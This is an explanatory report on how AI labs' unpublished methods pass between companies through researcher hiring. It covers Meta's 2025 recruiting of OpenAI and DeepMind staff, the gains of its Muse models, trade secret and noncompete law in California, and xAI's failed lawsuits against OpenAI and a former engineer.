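# How AI insights spread when researchers change labs: recruiting, trade secret lawsuits and California's ban on noncompetes

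## What a researcher can carry from one AI lab to another

Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the best current level, compete on computing power, data and methods. They can buy chips and much of the data, but their methods come largely from their own researchers, and they keep many of these methods unpublished. An insight is an unpublished idea or finding that someone can state briefly and that makes a model better or cheaper to train. People who know a lab's insights can leave for a competitor, so it is an open question whether a lab can keep an insight to itself when rivals would pay for it.

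What a researcher can carry to a new lab affects how long the old lab's lead lasts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, measures the value of better methods in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A lab that kept its own share of these gains to itself could train each new model for less than its rivals could. How long that advantage lasts depends on the transfer delay, the time between when one lab has an insight and when its rivals have it.

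A resignation reduces a lab's lead only if the researcher joins a rival, the knowledge goes with them, and the rival gains from it. A researcher can change jobs without passing on anything useful, and a training recipe does little for a company that lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry it out.

### Files, insights, tacit knowledge and skill

The most obvious things a researcher can take are files, such as code, datasets, design documents or a spreadsheet of experimental results. The copies are exact, and copying often leaves a trace on the employer's systems.

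An insight held in memory leaves no such trace, but only some insights are small enough to remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain with a custom training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorize. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

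Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down, such as how to judge which experiment to run next. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* quotes a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the few researchers who are smartest about AI had built up "tribal knowledge" that is almost impossible to replicate. General skill is the programming, statistics and grasp of the published literature that any good researcher in the field has.

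These can be hard to separate, as an invented example shows. A researcher spends two months testing a data mix, the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and so on in a training set. The mix fails because, above a certain share of code, the model gets worse at nearly everything else. She then joins a rival whose team is about to try the same thing. She has taken no files, but she advises the team against the test, which saves them two months and the computing time it would have used.

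The spreadsheet she left behind was a file. The fact that the mix fails above that share is an insight, although a negative one. If she can also recognize from the first day of a training run that it is going the way hers went, that is tacit knowledge. Her habit of trying a mix on a small model before a large one is general skill. All of it may come out in one conversation, and she may not know which part belonged to her old employer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as a distinct security risk partly because these employees might not recognize that what they remember is a proprietary insight.

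### What the law can reach

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Files easily fit this definition. The litigator Maxwell Pritt explains that both California's statute and the federal one also cover information that a person merely remembers. Tacit knowledge is harder to protect, because an owner who cannot write it down will struggle to tell a court what it is. An employer cannot claim an employee's general skill as a trade secret.

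A researcher's failed result can also be a trade secret, which lawyers call a negative trade secret. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the 1979 model for most state laws, recognizes the value to a competitor of research proving "that a certain process will not work", as quoted by the American Bar Association. In its suit against Uber over self-driving cars, Waymo put the cost of finding out what didn't work at $50 million, Courthouse News reported.

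Such secrets are hard to enforce. Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret* says they are generally protectable in California, but courts and litigants have trouble telling them apart from an employee's general knowledge and experience. The firm's *Failures Are Valuable IP* recounts that William Alsup, the judge in the Waymo case, asked whether an engineer was really supposed to "get a frontal lobotomy" before the next job. Jones Day (2025) adds that courts reject negative claims that are broad or vague. The old lab would therefore have a better case over "this mix fails above this share of code" than over "be careful with code", though either warning would save the rival most of the two months. An employee who keeps the secret may have to say nothing while her new team pursues an approach she knows will fail, as IPWatchdog's *How to Change Jobs and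 Embrace Inefficiency* (2018) describes.

A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which an employee promises not to disclose or use the employer's confidential information. It covers much of the same information as trade secret law, including files and remembered insights, and lets the employer sue for breach of contract if the employee breaks that promise. It does not make the employee's general skills the employer's property.

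The other two instruments restrict the person. A noncompete is a contract term that bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a set time. The competitor gets none of the four during that time, so nobody has to sort secrets from skill. California refuses to enforce nearly all noncompetes, so labs there rely on secrecy law and confidentiality agreements. Garden leave is a period in which the employer keeps paying a departing employee who may not work for anyone else. It also holds back all four, but it harms insights most, because they go stale, and skill much less. Google DeepMind has reportedly put some senior researchers on a full year of garden leave, which one former employee called "forever in AI" in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*.

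### How much there is to carry

The best-known claim about the value of insights comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He said at a public event in March 2025 that some of the methods labs keep secret are worth $100 million and amount to no more than "a few lines of code" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He gave no example, and he had a reason to put the figure high, because he was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage by China. But the figure is plausible. In the same conversation he spoke of models that cost a billion dollars or more to train, and at that price a method that saves a tenth of the compute is worth $100 million the first time it is used.

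Even a valuable secret may explain little of why one lab is ahead of another. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected training compute and benchmark scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split the differences in score into the effect of compute, progress shared by the whole field, an effect specific to each company, and a remainder specific to each model. Company effects accounted for 14–18% of the differences. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90%. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top models at the two ends of their data, company technique contributed about a tenth as much as scale.

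This result is less conclusive than it seems for the labs that poach from one another the most. The estimated effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish these companies from small developers. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and relies on outside estimates of compute for many closed models. A more basic problem is that if one lab discovers something and every other lab has it three months later, the regression will tend to count it as shared progress. Shared progress reduced compute requirements 7.5-fold over the period. A small company effect is therefore what one would expect whether labs had few secrets or had many and lost them quickly.

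*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), a post by Buck Shlegeris and Anders, gives the view of Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He imagines choosing between a job at a frontier lab, with an employee's normal access to private information, and a crystal ball that shows him what he would otherwise know some months from now, including rumors. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball showed him 2.5 months ahead, and he says the lab employees he asked gave similar answers.

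Shlegeris doubts that the labs have much "secret sauce". Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones, although their developers have less compute and worse data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Shlegeris concedes that this makes the open developers' methods look better than they are, because they probably trained their models partly on the output of closed ones.

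He gives few examples of secrets that did matter. One is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published them in 2022. The laws show how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data, and their finding, that developers should use more data than they had been using, fits in a sentence. The other main example is OpenAI's early work on reasoning. The project, called Q*, existed by November 2023, ten months before the company released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. That gap is four times his average of 2.5 months. The average therefore probably reflects a lopsided distribution, in which most private information is worth very little and an occasional item is worth most of a year.

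This is one person's guess, and he says he is not very sure of it. He is unusually well connected, so an ordinary outsider would gain more than he would from a job at a lab. Compartmentalization, the practice of limiting each secret to the few employees who need it, reduces that gain. He estimates that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the knowledge gap between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive. He expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term as competition pushes labs to release models sooner, but he thinks it may grow a great deal if one lab gets far ahead and stops releasing its best work.

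He was mainly estimating how far inside information would help him make AI safer. For that purpose, he ranks algorithms and architecture last among the kinds of inside knowledge, behind safety practices and early news of what models can do. A rival would rank them near the top, so his figure doesn't measure commercial lead and could be well below the delay a competitor would care about.

### The other ways out

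Ideas also spread between labs without anyone changing jobs. Labs still publish, though less freely. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun holding back some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months (cited in Fortune, 2026). Researchers also talk. Shlegeris gets "great gossip" about one company from friends at another, and occasionally someone volunteers what sounds to him like an important commercial secret. The Journal's reporters found researchers from rival labs who had lived in the same San Francisco group houses and discussed papers there.

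A competitor can also learn from the product through distillation, which, as people now loosely use the word, means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. This transfers the model's capabilities without revealing how its developer achieved them. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described distillation as a common way to make synthetic training data. Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that it can make a developer's compute several times more effective.

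A lab's insights can also get out through theft or by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalog 44 ways an adversary could obtain them, and the experts they consulted worried most about methods that rely on people, including bribery, planted job candidates and innocent-seeming questions at conferences. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, as Nolan (2026) reported.

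Finally, two labs may find the same thing independently, and often knowing that something can be done is enough for a second lab to work out how. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months, working from little more than an outline of its design. Several labs released reasoning models of their own within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI reports a secondhand account that Anthropic needed only about two weeks from the announcement. Even with an exact date for the copy, the length of the delay would be uncertain, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

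All this makes it hard to credit a hire with spreading a particular insight. Somebody would have to show that the new employer lacked the insight before the researcher arrived, that she supplied it, and that the company would not soon have had it anyway. Outsiders can rarely see this, and insiders can misjudge it. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other labs already knew about its method for training reasoning. The labs also have ties unrelated to any one hire. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies that invest in one another, buy one another's services and recruit from the same small pool. Even Waymo, which persuaded a judge that an engineer had taken its files, never proved that the information reached Uber, according to Courthouse News.

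In the invented case, the rival might have dropped the data mix the week after the researcher arrived because of her warning, something an engineer heard at a party, or a small-scale test of its own that had just failed. Her warning most plausibly saved it time. Tacit knowledge is harder to pick up from papers, gossip and model outputs. Epoch AI notes that two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, despite everything they can read, overhear and copy. If a hire brings something that a competitor could not soon have got another way, it is more likely to be the judgment that makes some of those experiments unnecessary than any single fact about their results.

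## Meta's 2025 recruiting and the movement of researchers since

In the spring of 2025, Meta had plenty of money and computing power, but its Llama 4 models had fallen short of expectations. It also had no reasoning model, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all did. That summer it hired people who had built its rivals' models. On June 30, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had brought in through a $14.3 billion investment in his data company, Scale AI, would lead it with Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Zuckerberg wrote that a small group inside the division would start on a new generation of models and "get to the frontier in the next year or so".

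The memo named 11 researchers: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the startup Sesame. Two days earlier, Gurman and Wagner (2025), in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*, had reported that four of the seven from OpenAI signed on the same Friday. Shengjia Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4 and had led OpenAI's work on synthetic data. Jiahui Yu had led its perception team. Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren had both led post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one.

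According to the memo, six of the seven had helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, a type of model Meta lacked. Jack Rae, from DeepMind, had led the early work on Chinchilla, whose scaling laws are among the few lab secrets known to have mattered. Reuters (2025) reported that Meta also hired Ruoming Pang, the head of Apple's foundation models team.

### Offers, counteroffers and returns

The amounts Meta paid are less certain than the names of the people it hired. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026), Meta replied that only a few leadership roles would get that much, and that the figure was for the whole pay package, not just a signing bonus.

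The larger figures come from press reports. The Decoder, in *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025), gives a reported maximum of $300 million over four years. The largest reported offer was to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered him a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and a strong share price. He turned it down and joined Meta some months later for undisclosed pay, as Yang (2026) relays on the Chinese site DoNews.

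After Meta hired away several of OpenAI's staff, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to his team on June 28 that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Meta's hires by then included three members of the team that helped open OpenAI's Zurich office (Ngo, 2025, *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'*). To keep others from leaving, Chen said, he and Altman were working around the clock to talk to people with offers, and OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", or adjusting pay (The Decoder, *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*).

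Two of the recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, quit within a month and returned to OpenAI, The Decoder reported. Chaya Nayak, who had led generative AI work at Meta for years, also left for OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that Zhao threatened to go back too, and had signed the paperwork, before Meta gave him the title of chief scientist. Meta says he had led the lab's science from the start. A researcher who returns after a few weeks can tell the old employer about the new one, so knowledge could have moved in both directions that summer.

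### The moves of 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, lost staff to both Meta and OpenAI. Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rehiring Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, both co-founders, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. At least one more researcher followed them within days. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, attribute such losses mainly to pay and perhaps to a shortage of chips. In July another co-founder, Lilian Weng, left, and Axios cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

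Google lost two of its best-known researchers within days of each other in June. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Google had brought him back less than two years earlier through a $2.7 billion deal with his startup (Quartz, 2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

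In August, Metz left OpenAI again, this time for Meta (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026). Zoph joined Google DeepMind as a vice president of research the same week (Reuters, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, 2026). Both had moved from Thinking Machines to OpenAI only about eight months earlier, so anything they learned at OpenAI that spring was still recent when they joined its rivals.

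Meta's own recruits were leaving by then. Yu announced in August that he would found a startup, and Pang had already left. Albergotti (2026) reported on September 9, in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, that Tulloch was leaving too, after waiting for Meta to launch its new assistant. Tulloch did not tell colleagues where he was going.

Counts of these moves vary by source. Zuckerberg's memo lists seven people who moved from OpenAI to Meta. Entrepreneur's *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’* cites press reports of eight in two weeks, and in late July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported more than a dozen in two months. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automated tally of press coverage, finds 14 between January 2025 and August 2026, but it can include only people named in the press.

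The company Zeki Data made a broader count, using public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 60% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined one of three direct competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one it lost, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Anthropic's insights were therefore less exposed to departures than one might expect from its fame as a recruiter, although its many new hires also had to learn its methods.

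### Did Meta's models catch up?

If researchers take insights with them when they change labs, Meta's models should have gained on its rivals' models after the summer of 2025, and they did. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It scored 52 and came fourth, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Muse Spark* (2026). By September, 14 months after Zuckerberg's memo, a successor was behind only Anthropic's best models, which was close to the schedule he had set.

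| Release | Meta's model | Its score | Best rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 (Claude Opus 5) |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview | 62 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Artificial Analysis revises its index, so scores are comparable across a row but not down a column. The August scores come from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, which also gives scores for earlier models on the same version of the index. On that version, Meta rose from 43 in April to 51 in July and 54 in August. The September scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and the October scores from Alex Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

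A model's high rank doesn't last long. The September model scored 36 on a later version of the index, below the median of 38 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)*. In November, a new Meta model built to be cheap got the same score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the hires. Some of the jump from 18 to 52 came from adding reasoning, which Llama 4 lacked and which had already spread to several labs. Meta was also buying a lot of computing power. It planned to spend $64–72 billion on data centers in 2025, and MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes a three-year plan to spend over $600 billion in the United States. If compute accounts for most of the differences between frontier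 models, as Mertens and colleagues found, Meta would have gained ground even with a much less famous team.

Meta also reorganized while the hires were arriving. It dissolved its previous group for advanced AI, gave the new team full access to its infrastructure and kept that team apart from the rest of the company. Because the changes overlapped, outsiders can't separate the effects of the reorganization from those of the hiring.

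Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 57 on the August version of the index, three points more than Meta's model. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put it within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kahn and Goldman note that Chinese startups like Moonshot don't compete with the American labs for the same pool of researchers. Moonshot had other ways to learn from its rivals, such as distillation, but it got this close without hiring a team from OpenAI.

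LabIndex, a site that tracks AI models, reports, however, that Meta rebuilt its models from scratch in nine months and that Muse Spark matches Llama 4 Maverick with a tenth of the compute. That figure presumably comes from Meta. The compute needed for a given level of performance has historically halved every eight months, so the year between the two models should have cut it by a factor of about 2.8. Meta's methods therefore improved much faster than the field's usual pace, but part of the improvement was catching up with other labs, because Llama 4 was a poor starting point.

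The model's strengths also resembled those of the people who built it. Yu, Bi and Huiwen Chang, another OpenAI recruit, had worked on images, sound or both, and most of their colleagues from OpenAI had worked on reasoning. Artificial Analysis ranked Muse Spark second for vision among the models it had tested and found it strong on reasoning. The model did less well at coding and at agentic work, in which it carries out long tasks with tools, as *Life After Llama* also reports. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Meta may have wanted a model that was good with images for Instagram and its smart glasses, whoever built it.

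The recruits' judgment is a more likely explanation for Meta's recovery than any single insight they brought. Muse Spark came out nine months after the memo. If Shlegeris is right that a lab's private information is typically worth about two and a half months, most of what the recruits knew in June 2025 would have been old by then, although it could have saved Meta some false starts. Tacit knowledge stays useful for longer. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes such people as bringing judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit others. Meta's recovery fits that description well, but it is weak evidence that any particular OpenAI secret reached Meta, because outsiders don't know what the recruits said or what Meta's existing staff already knew.

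### The odds that someone leaves

A lab trying to keep an insight secret can lose it if even one person who knows it joins a rival while it is still valuable. The chance of this grows quickly with the number of people who know. To illustrate with an invented rate, suppose that each of *n* people who know the secret has a 5% chance per year of joining a rival, independently of the others. Each person's chance of not joining one is 0.95, so the chance that at least one person does in a given year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

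| People who know the secret | Chance that at least one joins a rival within a year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

The risk grows with time in the same way as it grows with the number of people who know an insight. At a constant rate, 20 people over three months carry the same 23% risk as five people over a year. A lab that needs only a short lead can therefore tell more people, and compartmentalization matters most for insights that would stay valuable for a long time.

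Real departures are not independent. The four OpenAI researchers signed with Meta on the same day, the Thinking Machines founders returned to OpenAI together, and Jumper's colleagues followed him. If the 20 people worked in four teams of five and each team stayed or left as a unit, the chance of losing anyone in a year would fall from 64% to 19%, though each person's chance of leaving would still be 5%. But the rival would then get five people at once, who could check one another's memory and piece together a method that each knew only in part.

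The rate of departures also varies over time. Of the 50 moves in Keenable's tally, 26 happened in June and July 2025, when Meta was building its lab. A rival with enough money can raise everyone's chance of leaving at the same time, so an average over quiet years understates the risk in a year like 2025.

Researchers can also leave a lab without disclosing its secrets. They may keep a secret, as their contracts require, or work on something it doesn't apply to. They may spend months on garden leave while it becomes outdated, or find that the new lab already knows it. When xAI sued over employees who had left for OpenAI, it had to allege more than their departure. If only one departure in four led to a disclosure, the yearly risk would fall from 64% to 22% for a secret that 20 people know, but it would still be 72% for one that 100 people know.

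## What trade secret law prohibits: xAI's cases against a former engineer and OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nearly all for OpenAI. xAI sued one of the engineers in August and OpenAI in September. It soon won a temporary order against the engineer. Its case against OpenAI failed twice, because a company is not automatically liable for what its recruits did before they arrived.

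### What a plaintiff must show

xAI brought trade secret claims in both suits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal statute of 2016. A plaintiff must show that it has a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means. These include theft, misrepresentation and "breach of a duty to maintain secrecy", in the words of the statute that xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against the engineer quotes.

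A frontier lab can usually show that it took precautions. xAI listed confidentiality agreements, security training, encrypted devices and software that detects unusual data transfers. Secrecy may be harder to show, because information doesn't qualify as a trade secret if others can readily work it out by proper means. In July 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies USA. It held that the trial court had wrongly told jurors that the defendant had to prove it could have discovered the claimed secrets lawfully, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. A lab that sues over an insight will therefore probably have to prove that its rivals could not easily have found it themselves, and AI labs often find the same things independently.

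Misappropriation is the hardest part to show when the defendant is the new employer. A company that learns a secret from a recruit is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the information was a trade secret and that the recruit had no right to share it. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) cites several earlier cases for this rule. The company can also be liable if it induced the theft or if an employee used the secret while working for it.

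A complaint normally has to survive a motion to dismiss before the plaintiff can search the defendant's records. At that stage the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they make the defendant's liability plausible, not just possible. The judge can therefore dismiss a case without deciding whether anyone took anything.

Some courts accept a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which lets them block an employee from taking a new job if the employee could not help using the old employer's secrets in it. A federal appeals court in Chicago made the doctrine famous in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a case about a manager who had left PepsiCo for Quaker. A California appeals court rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* explains that the court reasoned that such an order restricts employment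 itself, so it would impose a noncompete the employee had never signed, in a state that bans noncompetes.

Plaintiffs have tried to get around this. In a 2012 case in California, the chip-testing company FormFactor offered testimony from a clinical psychologist, who said that a former vice president "cannot do anything but use" what he had learned there. The judge excluded the testimony as irrelevant. The psychologist may well have been right about human memory, but California's rule lets people change jobs even if they can't forget what they know, and makes the old employer wait for evidence of something they did.

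### The case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train Grok, its main model, and had access to every part of the company's technology. The account of his departure consists of allegations from xAI's complaint.

xAI says it helped Li sell about $7 million of his shares, partly because it wanted to keep him. He received the last of the money on July 25, 2025, and the same day copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He renamed and compressed the files first and deleted his system logs. He resigned on July 28, having accepted a job at OpenAI. On August 1 he signed a certificate saying that he had returned everything.

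xAI noticed the transfer on August 11, during a routine review of security logs. It says that Li met its lawyers twice that week, with his own lawyer present, and admitted both the copying and the attempt to hide it, in person and in a handwritten statement. He then agreed to let investigators search his accounts, but the passwords he supplied did not open the most important one. His lawyer said he could not remember that password, which he had changed a week earlier. xAI sued on August 28.

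The share sale isn't evidence that he copied anything, though it makes the story more striking. The logs and the written statement are much stronger evidence, if they are what xAI says they are.

On September 2, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order that required Li to hand over his devices and accounts and barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew its offer. The judge also found that xAI was likely to win, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on the xAI cases by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. That finding was provisional, based on a partial record, and did not settle whether Li had taken any trade secrets. The order was also compatible with California's rejection of inevitable disclosure, because the judge based it on files that Li had allegedly copied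 and limited it to the time needed to remove them.

Li has contested xAI's demands for information, partly because he could be prosecuted. According to his filings, the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and he has learned that he is under criminal investigation. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count. He invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself, and the judge ruled on September 9 that he could do so question by question. His silence is not an admission, but xAI could ask a civil court to draw conclusions from it. The judge scheduled a hearing on a longer injunction for December 2, 2025. When she ruled in OpenAI's favor in February 2026, she wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees", which left the case against Li open.

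### The case against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on September 24, 2025, alleging that it had recruited xAI's staff in order to get source code and other secrets. Some reports describe Li as a new hire at OpenAI, but he never worked there. OpenAI's motion points out that xAI's own complaint says so.

A second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, did join OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had sent its source code from his work laptop to his own device, but also that he deleted the code while on garden leave. OpenAI replied that he could not have used code he no longer had at his new job. That argument applies only to the files, not to what he remembered, but xAI had not alleged that he used anything from memory.

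xAI also made much of a former finance executive who had described part of its data center business as its "secret sauce". OpenAI's motion says that he was talking about the data center team. If so, what he prized most was a group of skilled people, and trade secret law does not stop skilled people from leaving.

Judge Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026. She accepted for the purposes of the ruling that several employees had taken confidential information at around the same time, and that two of them had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter. But she wrote that the complaint contained no facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged the theft or that anyone had used stolen secrets after starting work there. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes how she dealt with the other employees. Two had kept work chats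 on their phones or other devices and later shared information from them with an unidentified third party. One had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centers after moving to OpenAI. xAI did not allege that the remaining two had taken anything.

The recruiter sent Li a link the day before Li allegedly copied the code. In its complaint, xAI suggested that the link led to cloud storage. In its answer, OpenAI (2025) published the emails and said that the link led to a folder of documents about pay and benefits, and that Li could not upload anything to it.

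The judge gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused, ruling that it should have investigated before it sued (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026). This is difficult for plaintiffs, because the rival holds the best evidence of what it did with a secret, and a plaintiff needs some evidence before it can get access to the rival's.

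xAI's new complaint focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training, which Li understood, and that it wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had already denied that the presentation took place.

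On June 15 the judge dismissed the suit again and did not allow another amendment. She held that asking candidates about their past work is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to encouraging them to reveal secrets. If it did, employers would risk a lawsuit whenever they asked about a candidate's last job (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). At most, xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the Act (as summarized in Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026)).

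The June ruling matters more than the February one for the spread of insights. A candidate can reveal an insight by answering an ordinary question about what they worked on last year. The candidate may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, but the company that asked is probably not liable unless it pressed for secrets or had reason to know it was hearing one.

xAI gave notice on July 13 that it would appeal. Hours later, OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs. Losing a case is not enough to justify such an award under the federal Act. Most courts require that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the plaintiff brought it for an improper purpose, and Beck Reed Riden describes awards as rare. In 2019, the appeals court that covers California reversed one because a meritless claim did not by itself prove a bad motive. OpenAI therefore had to show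 why xAI sued as well as how weak its case was.

### Proving use inside a trained model

xAI never reached the question of whether anything it lost had improved OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden thinks it would have been harder to answer than the ones it failed on. When a salesman takes a customer list, the old employer's customers start getting calls. When a programmer copies code, the copy may contain the same bugs. Outsiders who use a language model see only its answers, and a good answer does not reveal the data mix, the training schedule or the code behind it.

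The firm connects this to AI developers' incomplete understanding of how their own models work. That seems to be the smaller part of the problem, because a court can find out how a company trained a model without knowing how the model arrives at an answer. The company's code history, experiment logs and internal messages could show whether engineers used a stolen method, but the plaintiff can't see them until a judge lets the case proceed. Even then, negative insights would be hard to trace, because their only effect may be that engineers skip an experiment.

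Courts can infer from circumstances that a company used a trade secret. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company sued its former chief executive and its former head of hardware technology, accusing them of taking its source code to a new company, AllRide. WeRide could not compare the two companies' code, but AllRide had publicly demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of the men left. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar at the front center of the roof, as WeRide did, although most competitors put it elsewhere. The judge granted a preliminary injunction.

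The table compares that evidence with the evidence in some other cases in California.

| Case | Main evidence or allegations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WeRide v. Kun Huang (2019) | Rival developed its product implausibly fast and placed its radar in the same unusual position | Preliminary injunction |
| Mattson v. Applied Materials (2023) | Engineer emailed himself confidential documents and gave false answers when he left | Preliminary injunction against the engineer and his new employer |
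| Applied Medical v. Jarrells (2024) | Employee put a folder named "Good Stuff" on his new employer's computer | Jury found both liable |
| Flexport v. Freightmate AI (2025) | Former employee kept the secrets, and a similar product followed quickly | Claim survived a motion to dismiss |
| xAI v. OpenAI (2026) | Employees copied files before they joined, and OpenAI asked Li about his past work | Dismissed twice |

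Lin was also the judge in the Flexport case, which shows that plaintiffs can meet her standard. Flexport could allege that the new company still had the secrets and could point to a product, but xAI could do neither.

Fast progress would be weaker evidence of theft between frontier labs. Ten weeks looked damning for a new self-driving car company, but Anthropic reportedly needed only about two weeks to follow OpenAI into reasoning models, and theft isn't needed to explain that. Frontier labs have large teams, plenty of chips and much the same ideas, and they release new models often. To raise suspicion, a fast advance would also have to include something specific, such as an unusual design choice that matched the stolen one and had no other obvious origin.

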